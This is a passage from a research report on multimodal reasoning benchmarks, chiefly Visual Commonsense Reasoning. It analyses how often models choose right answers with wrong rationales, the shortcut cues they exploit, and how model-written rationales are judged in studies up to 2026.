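The sampled-answer method has no such leak, and its choices of answer and rationale depart from independence. The model picked the right rationale after 60% of its right answers but only 44% of its wrong ones, and its Q→AR was 4 points above the product of the other two scores. This is consistent with the supplied answer having hidden a link between the two choices, but two other results complicate the evidence. The method's answers were the least accurate of the group, which Ayyubi and colleagues attribute to having enough computing power for only 64 draws at each training step. The new baseline's Q→AR is also 2 points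 above the product of its other two scores, which is odd for a system that supplies its wrong answers at random.

The experiment also changes what "wrong answer, right rationale" means. If a model attributes the pointed gun to a personal grudge and then picks the rationale about the bank vault, that rationale is scored as correct even though it does not support the model's answer. The model may have identified the right evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion, or it may have matched the rationale to the question without using its answer.

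When the network chose among all 16 answer-rationale pairs, it got 61.6% of the answers right but only 13.8% of the rationales, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Ayyubi and colleagues suggest that the network could not tell apart pairs that share a rationale and differ only in the answer.

Another experiment gave errors on rationales four times the weight of errors on answers during training. With softmax, the rationale score rose from 61.6% to 62.2% while the answer score fell from 63.8% to 58.1%. With Gumbel-softmax, the rationale score did not change and the answer score fell by 5 points. In these networks, at least, the two skills competed with each other, whereas both scores might have improved if learning to find reasons helped a model find answers.

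The leaderboard's organizers could run a version of this test on every entry, because each submission includes the rationales a model would choose after each of the four possible answers, including any wrong answer it gave. The public scores use only the rationales chosen after the correct answer.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The leaderboard stops in July 2024, but a few later papers report VCR scores. In *Vision-Centric Activation and Coordination for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) give all three scores for VaCo-13B, a model trained to reproduce both text and the outputs of specialized vision systems, such as one that estimates depth. On the validation set it scored 89.2% on Q→A, 89.8% on QA→R and 79.8% on Q→AR. It therefore chose the right answer but the wrong rationale on 9.4% of questions, and the reverse on 10.0%. If the two choices were independent,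 Q→AR would be 80.1%, so here too they were almost unrelated. ASMv2-13B, a 2024 model that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, scored 87.8%, 88.8% and 78.4%, which also gives 9.4% right answers with wrong rationales.

Some recent work still uses much older designs. *Causal Debiasing for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) takes MSGT, a model built specially for VCR, and adds a method for reducing shortcuts. On the ordinary validation set, the share of right answers with wrong rationales was 18.9% without the method and 19.1% with it.

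All three scores are needed to calculate the share of each outcome. *Can Argus Judge Them All?* (Joshi, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) reports 79.5% on answers and 75.8% on rationales for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general-purpose model with no special training for the task. Without a Q→AR score, the model's share of right answers with wrong rationales could be anywhere from 3.7% to 24.2%. It would be 19.2% if getting the answer right and getting the rationale right were independent. The scores call for some caution because they are reported as test-set results, but the test set's correct answers are not public and the model is not on the leaderboard.

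No one seems to have published all three scores for the leading commercial models of 2025 and 2026. The top entry has matched human performance since 2024, so the original VCR has little room left to distinguish such models.

*MMCOMET* (Kim, Cabral and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder by asking models to pick the rationale from the question alone, so that they could not infer it from the correct answer. On the full validation set, Qwen3-VL-8B picked the right rationale 65.3% of the time, the larger Qwen3-VL-32B 72.1% and InternVL3-38B 73.8%. Adding relevant facts from a database of everyday knowledge linked to images raised these scores by only 0.3 to 1.5 points.

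These models are years newer than GPT4RoI but score 17 to 26 points below the 91.0% it reached on the standard rationale stage. Part of that gap is presumably because they were not given the answer, but the models and their training also differ, and Kim and colleagues do not report how the same models score when given the answer. They do not report Q→A scores either, so we cannot tell from these results whether the models would have answered correctly on the questions where they found the right rationale.

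## Controlled tests: removing the image, changing the words and asking about details

A model can pick the right option by using the picture, general knowledge or a shortcut in the wording. To tell these apart, researchers change one thing at a time. If they remove the picture, the score shows how well the model does with the text alone. If they reword the options but keep the meaning, a drop in the score shows that the model depended on particular words. They can also ask about a detail that supports the answer, to see whether the model gets it right.

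### Answering without the picture

In a 2023 study, Li and colleagues tested UNITER, VL-BERT and VILLA, three models from 2019 and 2020. They removed either the picture or the text that precedes the options. That text is the question at the answer stage, and the question plus the correct answer at the rationale stage. The table shows UNITER's results, with the last two columns calculated from the scores.

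| Input | Q→A | QA→R | Q→AR | Right answer, wrong rationale | Wrong answer, right rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 74.4% | 76.9% | 57.5% | 16.9% | 19.4% |
| No picture | 59.6% | 68.6% | 41.0% | 18.6% | 27.6% |
| No question or supplied answer | 59.3% | 57.2% | 34.5% | 24.8% | 22.7% |

Removing the image lowered UNITER's score by 14.8 points on answers but only 8.3 on rationales, and the other two models' scores fell by amounts within about a point of these. This supports Li and colleagues' suspicion that the models match rationales to the wording of the supplied answer.

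Without the picture, UNITER still got both parts right on 41.0% of questions, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Even a right answer with a right rationale is therefore weak evidence that a model understood the scene. The share of right answers with wrong rationales rose only from 16.9% to 18.6% when the picture was removed, so this figure barely distinguishes a model given the picture from one without it.

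The last row shows a different shortcut. UNITER chose the correct answer 59.3% of the time without being given the question. VCR's wrong options come from questions about other pictures, so some mention things that don't fit the picture shown, and a model can reject those without the question.

These scores measure how often a shortcut could work, but not how often a model relies on it. UNITER could pick 68.6% of the correct rationales without the picture, but it may still use the picture for many of those questions when it is available. A rationale chosen without the picture may also be a good one. For example, someone told that two people are robbing a bank could guess that the reason has something to do with a vault.

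### Clues that pass between answers and rationales

In a 2022 paper, Li and colleagues removed the question from the rationale stage but kept the correct answer. Scores barely changed. R2C fell from 67.2% to 66.3%, and two similar networks also fell slightly, HGL from 70.6% to 69.8% and CCN from 70.5% to 70.4%. Li and colleagues conclude that the models mostly match words in the rationale to words in the answer. In one of their examples, R2C answered correctly but chose a wrong rationale that repeated "[person1]" and "attractive" from the text before it.

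The small drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than the example, because VCR's answers are full sentences, and one about two people robbing a bank makes it fairly clear what the question was. A careful person who saw only the picture and the answer would probably lose little accuracy too.

Rationales also reveal answers. When Li and colleagues gave networks the right rationale and had them choose the answer, accuracy was 92.6% with R2C's design, 92.9% with CCN's and 93.1% with that of a third model, TAB-VCR. R2C gets 63.8% without the rationale, so the rationale eliminated about four fifths of its errors. People scored 91.0% from the picture and question alone. The leaderboard's rule that entrants finalize their answers before they turn to the rationales is therefore very important.

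Li and colleagues used this leak to connect the two stages during training, in a method called ARC (Answering and Reasoning Coupling). They first train a "teacher" network that chooses the answer with the right rationale in view. The ordinary answer network, which doesn't see the rationale, then learns to imitate the teacher's probabilities as well as to match the answer key. ARC softens both networks' probabilities first:

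p_i = exp(y_i / T) / Σ_j exp(y_j / T)

Here y_i is a network's raw score for answer i, and T is a number above 1. If two answers have raw scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities are 88% and 12% without softening (T = 1) but 73% and 27% with T = 2. The softer version tells the answer network more about how the teacher ranks the wrong answers. A weight α between 0 and 1 balances the two goals:

loss = α × (mismatch with the teacher) + (1 − α) × (mismatch with the answer key)

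The rationale network learns from the same teacher, but its training pushes its internal representation of the right rationale towards the teacher's representation of the right answer, and those of the wrong rationales away from it. Neither network can use the teacher during the test, so the rationale cannot leak into the answers there.

The table gives the validation scores without and with ARC. The last column is calculated.

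| Model | Q→A | QA→R | Q→AR | Right answer, wrong rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2C | 63.8% → 66.2% | 67.2% → 69.1% | 43.1% → 45.9% | 20.7% → 20.3% |
| CCN | 66.6% → 69.0% | 68.3% → 71.1% | 45.5% → 49.3% | 21.1% → 19.7% |
| TAB-VCR | 69.9% → 70.5% | 72.2% → 73.1% | 50.6% → 51.8% | 19.3% → 18.7% |
| VL-BERT | 72.6% → 72.8% | 74.0% → 74.7% | 54.0% → 54.5% | 18.6% → 18.3% |
| UNITER | 74.4% → 74.5% | 76.9% → 77.1% | 57.5% → 57.7% | 16.9% → 16.8% |

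ARC helped the older networks by a few points and did almost nothing for UNITER. CCN's gain on rationales is uncertain, because the model's starting score is 68.3% here but 70.5% in the test without the question. Measured from the higher figure, the gain is 0.6 points instead of 2.8.

ARC also did little to connect the models' choices of answer and rationale. The models got slightly better at each stage, but every model's Q→AR score was still within 0.3 points of what it would be if getting the answer right and getting the rationale right were independent.

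### Rewording the options

Ye and Kovashka (2021), in *A Case Study of the Shortcut Effects in Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, found a cue in VCR's wording: the right option tends to mention the same people as the question. For example, one question asks what [person1] thinks of [person2]'s dress. The right answer mentions both people and the dress. One wrong answer says only that "she" does not approve, and another mentions [person2] but not [person1].

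The right option shares the most person and object tags with the text before it in 67.8% of the answer questions and 65.2% of the rationale questions. These figures presumably include ties, since a third wrong answer about the dress also names both people. If so, a model that only counted shared tags would score somewhat lower than this.

Adversarial Matching doesn't prevent this, because it only stops the correct option from being recognizable from its text without the question. People who write a full answer tend to repeat the names in the question, and an answer borrowed from another question is less likely to match those names.

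To measure the effect, Ye and Kovashka reversed the cue. They replaced the tags in the right option with pronouns, and replaced pronouns and other people's tags in the wrong options with the tag of the person in the question. One question asks where [person2] is going. They changed the right option from "[person2] is going into the store" to "He is going into the store", and changed a wrong option about [person1] going to the bathroom to be about [person2]. R2C then chose the wrong option about the bathroom.

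The tests covered R2C, HGL, TAB-VCR and B2T2, a model built on BERT. On 16,154 questions about a single person, accuracy fell by 3.7 to 6.6 points for answers and 4.2 to 6.3 points for rationales. On 3,657 questions about groups, it fell by an average of only about 2 points for answers and 1 point for rationales.

These modest drops show that the models used the cue but did not rely on it entirely. In the altered questions, the tags often point to a wrong option, so a model that relied only on them would do very badly. The four models still chose the correct answer in 58% to 66% of the single-person cases. Some of the drop may also come from wrong options that the edit accidentally made true. For example, in a question about how [person2] feels, the edit turned "[person1] is very excited" into a claim about [person2], who might well be excited.

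A harsher test hid one word in each option, chosen to hurt the performance of a trained copy of B2T2 the most. Accuracy fell by 14 to 34 points across the four models and two stages. About a quarter of the hidden words were person tags, and many others were words such as "he", "is" and "they", whose absence shouldn't matter much to a person. A few were words such as "not", whose removal changes the meaning.

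Ye and Kovashka also kept only the three most influential words of each answer, and R2C's accuracy rose from 63.8% to 65.9%. This is less damning than it sounds because the program used the answer key to select the words. It kept the words that most supported a right answer and those that most counted against a wrong one, so the selection itself leaked information about which option was right.

To reduce the problem, they hid 30% of the words at random at the start of training and gradually lowered the share. This raised B2T2's answer score from 68.5% to 69.9% on the ordinary questions and from 63.3% to 65.9% on the altered single-person ones. Training directly on altered questions worked less well. It raised the score on altered questions to 78.8% but lowered the score on ordinary ones to 67.0%, presumably because the model had learned the reversed cue.

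In a 2022 paper, Li and colleagues tried a broader rewording, using an online tool to replace verbs and nouns with synonyms in questions, answers and rationales. R2C fell from 63.8% to 52.8% on answers and from 67.2% to 54.7% on rationales, and CCN and TAB-VCR lost 12 to 14 points. The share of questions on which R2C chose the right answer but the wrong rationale, calculated from its scores, rose from 20.7% to 23.5%. The scenes and intended reasons did not change, so this rate depends partly on how the options are phrased.

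The rewording tool's English was poor, though. It changed "He's about to start singing" to "He's around to begin singing", which would slow down a human reader too. Training the language component further on the reworded text recovered 2.4 of the 11 points R2C had lost on answers and 5.2 of the 12.5 it had lost on rationales, so unfamiliar wording explains some of the drop.

### Changing the person in the question

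Changing a person tag in a question, for example from [person1] to [person5], should change the answer of a model that follows the tags, because the question is now about someone else. Li and colleagues (2023) replaced tags at random, and none of the three models lost more than 1.1 points on any VCR score. The models evidently made little use of the tags to tell people apart.

Kim, Kang and Lee (2023), in *Examining Consistency of Visual Commonsense Reasoning based on Person Grounding*, built a stricter test from 159 VCR questions. They changed the person each question asks about so that the correct answer became a different one of the same four options. One question asks whether a person in the picture will sit down. For [person5], the answer is that she will soon if she doesn't dance, while for [person1] it is no. Five crowd workers checked each question, and their majority vote decided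 the correct answer.

The last column below, calculated from Kim and colleagues' results, shows the share of pairs in which the model chose the same option for both people. That option must be wrong for at least one of them.

| Model | Original question | Changed person | Both right | Same option for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 62.9% | 41.5% | 21.4% | 58% |
| UNITER | 61.8% | 43.4% | 19.7% | 58% |
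| VILLA | 61.2% | 42.8% | 20.4% | 57% |
| VL-BART | 70.4% | 39.0% | 24.5% | 59% |
| VL-T5 | 69.2% | 42.1% | 23.9% | 52% |
| MERLOT-Reserve | 69.2% | 39.6% | 24.5% | 36% |
| People | 91.6% | 92.4% | 87.8% | 6% |

Five of the six models gave the same answer for both people more than half the time. When that answer is right for the original person, the model may well have reached it the wrong way, since the answer apparently did not depend on whom the question was about. MERLOT-Reserve changed its answer more often, but when it did, it usually got at least one of the two questions wrong.

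These percentages don't apply to VCR as a whole. Kim and colleagues deliberately picked people who were doing or intending different things, and they left out "why" and "where" questions. The test also includes no rationales. A model might choose the same option twice because it fails to match a tag to the right region, even if its reasoning about the person it selects is sensible.

Kim and colleagues also trained VILLA to spot mismatched person tags and fill in missing ones. The share of pairs with both answers right rose from 20.4% to 25.7%, but accuracy on ordinary VCR answers fell from 74.8% to 74.0%. They suspect that misleading cues had raised the ordinary VCR score. The drop is small, but it suggests that a model can improve at the intended task and still score slightly lower on the benchmark.

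### Asking about supporting details

Selvaraju and colleagues asked Pythia, a leading system of 2018, sub-questions that can reveal right answers without support, such as calling bananas ripe but getting their color wrong. When Pythia answered the main question correctly, 28% of its sub-answers were wrong, and 9.02% of the time every sub-answer for that question was wrong. Those last cases are more suspicious, because one missed detail could be an accident.

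Crowd workers wrote the sub-questions, about three for each main question. To check them, Selvaraju and colleagues showed other workers the sub-questions and their answers but not the picture. Most of these workers could answer 89.3% of the main questions, compared with 52% when they had neither the picture nor the sub-questions. The details are therefore usually enough to answer the main question, but a model may not need them. A model could judge that a banana is ripe from its black spots and still get its main color wrong. It might also recognize the color but fail to connect it with the word "yellow".

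Selvaraju and colleagues consider the reverse outcome clearer evidence of bad reasoning, because a model that identifies the bananas as yellow but answers that they aren't ripe has failed to draw the obvious conclusion. However, the workers saw all the sub-questions for a picture together, while the published shares count each one separately. A model that gets one detail right may still miss another that it needs to answer the main question.

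Pythia answered 72% of the sub-questions correctly when its main answer was right and 58% when it was wrong. This 14-point gap is much larger than R2C's gap of about 1 point in rationale accuracy on VCR. Pythia did not receive the right main answer before the sub-question, whereas models on VCR receive the right answer before choosing a rationale. The result is consistent with the idea that supplying the answer hides a link between the two choices on VCR, though the datasets and models differ in many other ways.

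Selvaraju and colleagues then trained Pythia to attend to the same parts of the picture for a main question and its sub-questions. Cases with a right main answer and a wrong sub-answer fell from 19.7% to 16.2% of the total, but cases with a wrong main answer and a right sub-answer rose from 17.4% to 19.3%. When the sub-questions were balanced so that guessing common answers gave no advantage, the share of right main answers accompanied by right sub-answers hardly changed (75.7% before, 75.8% after). Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning which sub-answers are common.

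*Understanding ME?* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to VCR, with about 630,000 multiple-choice sub-questions written by a program. The program breaks a caption, a question and its answer, or an entry in a database of everyday facts into simple statements, such as "the boy is in front of people". It turns each statement into a question ("what is the boy in front of?") and makes wrong options by swapping in related words. On a human-corrected sample, individual crowd workers got 89% of the questions right, and the majority vote of five workers got 99%.

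VL-BERT, UNITER and VILLA answered 76% to 78% of the VCR questions correctly but only 55% to 61% of the sub-questions. Evidently, models that chose the right answer about a scene often could not identify simple related facts. Part of the gap may come from the unfamiliar style of machine-written questions, but training on such questions raised the sub-question scores to only 59% to 66%.

Wang and colleagues also report that the models got both the VCR question and a given sub-question right only 42% to 48% of the time, but they seem to have calculated these figures instead of counting. Each one equals the model's VCR score multiplied by its sub-question score, to within about 0.01 points, if VL-BERT's VCR score is the 75.67% given elsewhere in the paper. After the extra training, VILLA's three figures match only if they use UNITER's VCR score of 77.12%, which looks like a spreadsheet error.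 If the figures were counts, they would mean that about a third of all questions had a right main answer and a wrong sub-answer.

If the figures were calculated by multiplying accuracy rates, they assume that the main answers and sub-answers are independent, so they cannot measure how consistent the models were. VL-BERT scored 75.5% on VCR and 55.0% on the visual sub-questions, so the true share of questions where it got the main answer right but the visual sub-answer wrong could be from 21% to 45%.

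### Newer models and pictures that defy common sense

The models discussed so far all predate 2025. *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer ones on a related problem, in which common sense is the shortcut. It uses 300 pairs of generated pictures that differ in one detail, where one picture is ordinary and the other contains an anomaly, such as a hand with six fingers, a blue banana or a mouse hunting a cat. A model can get the ordinary picture right by reporting what is usually true, so the anomalous one tests whether it uses what is in the picture.

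Each model received one picture at a time and answered a yes-or-no question and a multiple-choice question, worded the same for both pictures in a pair. The table gives the multiple-choice results. Its last column, which is calculated, shows how often the model gave the commonsense answer for the anomalous picture.

| Model | Ordinary picture right | Anomalous picture right | Commonsense answer to anomalous picture |
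|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.0% | 81.7% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 95.6% | 74.4% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.3% | 71.7% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3% | 66.0% | 25% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 91.7% | 64.7% | 27% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0% | 64.7% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7% | 58.9% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 94.3% | 53.3% | 37% |

The average drop from ordinary to anomalous pictures was 25.7 points (the paper's text gives 25.20, but its table averages 25.70). For yes-or-no questions it was 16.4 points. Most of each model's errors on the anomalous pictures were the commonsense option, which describes what is usually true. Its share ranged from 58% to 86% across models, compared with the third expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options.

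Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception on yes-or-no questions, answering 90.3% correctly on anomalous pictures and 87.7% on ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that cautious models may say "no" more often when a question mentions something odd. That would raise accuracy on anomalous pictures, where "no" tends to be correct, and lower it on ordinary ones.

The share of ordinary questions that GPT-5.4 answers from habit could be lower or higher than 30%. It could be lower because a model might count five fingers on an ordinary hand and still miss a sixth on another. It could be higher if the model relies on habit for ordinary pictures and notices only the most glaring anomalies. The figure also may not apply to VCR, since CDH-Bench covers counts, properties and relations between things, while many VCR questions are about motives and feelings.

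Writing out reasoning before answering improved accuracy. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B got 60.5% of the anomalous multiple-choice questions right, against 46.0% for the ordinary version. The 8B model gained 8 points, but the commonsense option made up a larger share of its remaining errors (89%, up from 79%). In one example, the smallest reasoning model was shown a six-fingered hand and listed thumb, index, middle, ring and pinky, the five fingers of a normal hand.

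A picture's most conspicuous features are another cue. In the examples from *MMCOMET*, the test that withheld the correct answer from the rationale stage, recent models without extra commonsense facts typically chose rationales that mentioned those features. Adding a relevant fact didn't always help. In one scene of surprise, the added facts included someone widening their eyes in alarm, but the model still chose a wrong rationale about the social situation.

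On some tests, recent models still answer many questions correctly without the picture. *HumanVQA* (2026), a set of 960 questions about images, includes such a test of older and newer models. GPT-6-Luna's score fell from 88.4% with the pictures to 54.3% without them, and all the models' scores fell to between 49% and 60%. Outside knowledge can help even more on exam questions. In *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.0% without the visual material, compared with about 26% for guessing.

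Models succeed without seeing the image much less often when answers are free-form. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) has 522 tasks that require intuitive judgments about pictures. A model that wasn't shown the pictures passed only 4 tasks on all three attempts, though it passed 67 at least once. One question was whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the conductor or director of the group. The model correctly said no and explained that the director was too far away, though it had no way of knowing the distance.

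Another question asked what had created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, and what visible evidence supported the answer. Without the picture, the model answered that it was a flash flood or debris flow and cited exposed roots, uprooted trees and broken logs. The mud and rescue workers mentioned in the question were enough to suggest all of this. If the picture did show broken logs and uprooted trees, a reader comparing the two would find the rationale plausible, even though the model had produced it without the picture.

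## Rationales written by models and judged separately from the answers

A model that writes its own rationale has to produce a reason, usually for an answer it chose itself, so it can't succeed by spotting which of four options shares the most words with the answer. But free text has no answer key, so a judge has to decide whether the reason is good and which answer it should support.

When a model answers wrongly, a judge could pass or fail its rationale depending on whether they are asked if it fits the model's answer or the correct one. Suppose a model answers that the gunman in the robbery picture is pointing his gun because person2 has upset him, and explains that person2 looks angry. If person2 does look angry, the rationale fits the model's answer but doesn't support the correct answer, that a robbery is under way. Some researchers never show judges the rationales for wrong answers.

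### Early tests on VCR

In 2020, Marasović and colleagues had models write rationales for VCR. They gave the model the correct answer in advance, so only two of the four outcomes, the ones with a right answer, were possible. They built their system on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and added information from vision systems such as VisualCOMET, which generates guesses about what happened before a scene, what will happen next and what the people intend.

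Three crowd workers judged each rationale for 244 questions, one from each film. They decided whether the rationale supported the answer, first without the picture and then with it. A rationale that only repeated the answer did not count as support. The workers also said whether the rationale mentioned anything unrelated to the picture. The table gives the average share of favorable judgements, with a "weak yes" counted as a yes.

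| Source of rationale | Supports answer, picture hidden | Supports answer, picture shown | Nothing unrelated to the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, text only | 70.6% | 53.1% | 61.1% |
| GPT-2 with VisualCOMET's text | 73.9% | 60.9% | 70.2% |
| People | 90.7% | 87.2% | 91.7% |

The text-only model's rationales lost 17.5 points once the workers saw the picture, while the human rationales lost only 3.5. Many of the model's rationales evidently sounded reasonable but did not fit the scene. Even so, workers who saw the picture accepted more than half of the model's rationales, which were written without access to it. A plausible rationale is therefore weak evidence that a model used the picture, and so is a correctly chosen one.

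Ayyubi, Tanjim and colleagues (2020) wanted the model to explain its own answer. In *Generating Rationales in Visual Question Answering*, they connected ViLBERT, which chose the answer, to GPT-2, which wrote the rationale. GPT-2 received a blend of the four answers weighted by ViLBERT's probabilities, much like the blend in Ayyubi's 2019 experiment. One version left ViLBERT unchanged, and the other trained the two models together on both tasks.

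Three judges saw 100 questions, each with a rationale from both versions, and picked the one that better explained the answer. The majority preferred the jointly trained version 80 times. This is a preference, which a rationale can win by being less absurd than its rival. For a picture of military officers, the unchanged version wrote "Avon is about to cross the range to save Osiris", while the other at least mentioned military uniforms. (The odd names appear because the training data replaced person tags with random names.)

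The judges also saw the correct answer instead of the one the model had chosen, and ViLBERT was wrong about 30% of the time, so the 80% can't be divided among the four outcomes. Joint training didn't lower answer accuracy, which was 70.5% compared with 69.6% for the unchanged version, but in the 2019 experiment, giving rationales more weight in training had made the answers worse.

### What happens when wrong answers are dropped

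Kayser and colleagues built *e-ViL* partly because each group had judged explanations in its own way. For each model, they took 300 VCR questions that the model had answered correctly and showed each question to three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers answered the question themselves, then saw the model's explanation alongside the human one without knowing which was which. They judged each explanation by answering "Given the image and the question/hypothesis, does the explanation justify the answer?"

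A "yes" earned 1 point, a "weak yes" two thirds of a point, a "weak no" one third and a "no" zero. A model's rationale score is the average of these points, and its overall score is the rationale score multiplied by its accuracy. The last two columns are calculated.

| Model | Right answers | Rationale score | Overall score | Lost on right answers | Wrong answers, never judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
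| PJ-X | 39.0% | 52.7 | 20.6 | 18.4 | 61.0% |
| FME | 48.9% | 58.5 | 28.6 | 20.3 | 51.1% |
| RVT | 59.0% | 61.8 | 36.4 | 22.6 | 41.0% |
| e-UG | 69.8% | 65.1 | 45.5 | 24.3 | 30.2% |
| People | – | 77.3 | – | – | – |

RVT is the system from Marasović and colleagues, and e-UG is a combination of UNITER and GPT-2 that Kayser and colleagues built themselves.

e-ViL counts every explanation for a wrong answer as false, which merges two of the four outcomes. The last column shows what this leaves out. For e-UG, wrong answers with good rationales could make up anywhere from 0% to 30.2% of all questions. The rule makes sense for a benchmark that shouldn't reward models for explaining mistakes well, but it hides whether a model identified the right things in the scene.

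The "lost on right answers" column comes closest to a rate of right answers with wrong rationales, but it counts partial credit, so it is not the share of rationales that are bad. The loss rises from the weakest model to the strongest, even though the rationales improve, because stronger models have more right answers to explain. If e-UG's rationales had scored 77.3, as human-written ones did, the same right answers would still have lost 15.8 points, most of the current 24.3.

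The workers could also tick a rationale's main faults. Across the four models, they marked 31.2% of the VCR rationales as insufficient to justify the answer, 21.0% as untrue to the image and 11.7% as nonsensical.

### All four outcomes in a test of persuasive images

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, also judged the rationales for wrong answers, so their results cover all four outcomes. In their test, a model receives a picture and a message, such as "Make coffee at home", writes its reasoning about whether the picture conveys the message persuasively, and then answers yes or no. The task differs from VCR, but it also requires judging how people will react to a scene.

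Lee and colleagues count a rationale as valid if it is grounded, meaning that the picture supports its main claims, and consistent. A consistent rationale supports the answer the model gave, whether or not that answer is correct. They describe both criteria as aspects of faithfulness, but neither can show what produced the answer, so they are closer to plausibility as this report uses the terms.

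Other models judged the rationales, with GPT-6 Astra checking whether each one was grounded and GPT-5 checking whether it was consistent. Three of the study's authors labelled a sample to check how closely the models' judgments matched human ones.

The study tested four small open models before and after training them on written reasoning. For each model, a larger model from the same family was given the correct answers and wrote about 5,700 rationales for the training pictures. The table shows the shares of all questions before and after training, averaged over five runs. The averages for the two mixed outcomes are calculated.

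| Model | Both right | Right answer, invalid rationale | Wrong answer, valid rationale | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.3% → 61.5% | 20.9% → 13.3% | 25.0% → 20.3% | 13.8% → 4.9% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 39.7% → 51.9% | 16.3% → 20.8% | 25.4% → 20.3% | 18.5% → 7.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 25.0% → 61.1% | 30.7% → 15.0% | 17.7% → 19.1% | 26.7% → 4.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 26.4% → 60.9% | 25.5% → 12.4% | 19.9% → 20.0% | 28.3% → 6.7% |
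| Average | 32.9% → 58.9% | 23.4% → 15.4% | 22.0% → 19.9% | 21.8% → 5.9% |

The share with both a right answer and a valid rationale rose from 32.9% to 58.9%. Right answers rose from 56% to 74%, and valid rationales from 55% to 79%. Half the correct answers were yes and half were no, so the starting accuracy was barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Many of the early right answers with invalid rationales were therefore probably lucky guesses.

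Phi is the exception to the general improvement. It gave right answers with invalid rationales on a larger share of questions after training, but only because it answered more questions correctly. Among its right answers, 29% had invalid rationales both before and after training.

The choice of denominator matters even more for wrong answers with valid rationales. After training, they fell slightly as a share of all questions, from 22.0% to 19.9%, but rose from 51% to 77% of wrong answers. The models made fewer mistakes, but their rationales for those mistakes usually passed both tests.

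### Why valid rationales hardly predicted right answers

In this study, the answer and rationale were both right on 32.9% of questions before training and 58.9% afterwards, compared with the 31.1% and 58.5% expected if the two had been independent. The pattern is similar on VCR's leaderboard, where a model's choice of answer only weakly predicts its choice of rationale.

On VCR, models are given the correct answer before they choose a rationale, which may hide a link between right answers and right rationales. That can't be the reason here, because these models had to defend their own answers. A more likely cause is how a valid rationale is defined. If a model describes a picture accurately, argues that it is persuasive and answers yes, its rationale is valid even if most people found the picture unconvincing.

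In one example, the message is "Do not place flammable items near the gas stove" and the picture shows someone with a candle near a stove. The untrained model answered yes, and its rationale was that showing a hazard made the picture persuasive. The trained model correctly answered no, and its rationale was that the person seemed to be handling the candle safely and the picture showed no danger. Each rationale is consistent with its answer, but they rest on different interpretations of the scene.

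The definition also allows weak reasons. Lee and colleagues found that models often judged a picture persuasive just because it showed something related to the message, such as a coffee machine in a picture meant to encourage people to make coffee at home. GPT-6 Astra, which agreed with people on 90% of these judgements, found this shortcut in 65% of the untrained Phi's rationales for "yes" answers.

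At least a tenth of Phi's rationales must have used the shortcut and still counted as valid. Phi answered yes about 70% of the time, so rationales with the shortcut made up roughly 46% of its total, and 65% of all its rationales were valid. Workers in e-ViL might well have rejected the rationales that used the shortcut, because they had to decide whether the explanation justified the answer.

Right answers with invalid rationales are easier to interpret, because the definition covers clear mistakes. Lee and colleagues give examples from models rewarded during training only for correct final answers. One model called a police officer's first-aid kit a gift box but still correctly answered that the picture was a poor advertisement for emergency preparation. Another argued at length that the stove picture was persuasive and then correctly answered no.

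In the two comparisons these examples come from, 27 of 31 ungrounded rationales and 17 of 21 inconsistent ones came with right answers. Training that rewards only the answer does not directly discourage either fault.

Asking for a rationale can also change the answer. Before training, three of the four models did worse when they wrote their reasoning first than when they answered directly, and Phi's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on yes cases and on no cases) fell from 65.2% to 56.9%. The mixed outcomes therefore show how the models behave when they must explain their answers, and the same models might get different questions right when answering directly.

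### How strictness changes the rate

The same judgements can produce very different rates depending on how researchers add them up. The human-written VCR rationales in e-ViL score 51.3% if only a full "yes" counts, 77.3 with partial credit, and 87.9% if a "weak yes" counts in full. A reader could therefore report that about half of these rationales are fully convincing or that almost nine in ten are acceptable.

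The judge's instructions also matter. They required GPT-6 Astra to reject any rationale with a wrong central claim and to read text in the pictures exactly. In one example in the instructions, a generated picture of a sign contains the garbled slogan "Turn your Clutter into esosel is Treasure!" A rationale that quotes the slogan without the stray words fails, even though its point about selling clutter would be the same.

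Human judges were more lenient than GPT-6 Astra. On a separate sample of 300 rationales, the majority of three human judges accepted 271 as grounded, while GPT-6 Astra accepted 247. By the human standard, more rationales in the main results would probably count as valid, and the share of right answers with invalid rationales would be lower.

In *Understanding Figurative Meaning through Explainable Visual Entailment*, Saakyan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) asked models whether a picture supported or contradicted a caption and why. The pictures or captions used metaphors, idioms, sarcasm or humor, so a literal reading often failed. A program scored how similar each explanation was to a reference, and a correct answer counted only if that score reached a set threshold.

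The table gives F1 scores, which combine how many of a model's labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds. The scores in the first column don't take the explanations into account.

| Model | Answer only | Explanation scores at least 53 | Explanation scores at least 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64.0 | 56.2 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4 with five examples | 69.4 | 62.0 | 49.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.1 | 45.4 | 22.3 |
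| LLaVA-7B trained on this dataset | 72.8 | 60.7 | 47.1 |
| The same, trained with a white square for each picture | 64.8 | 53.3 | 39.4 |
| LLaVA-7B trained on literal captions | 54.3 | 4.1 | 0.6 |

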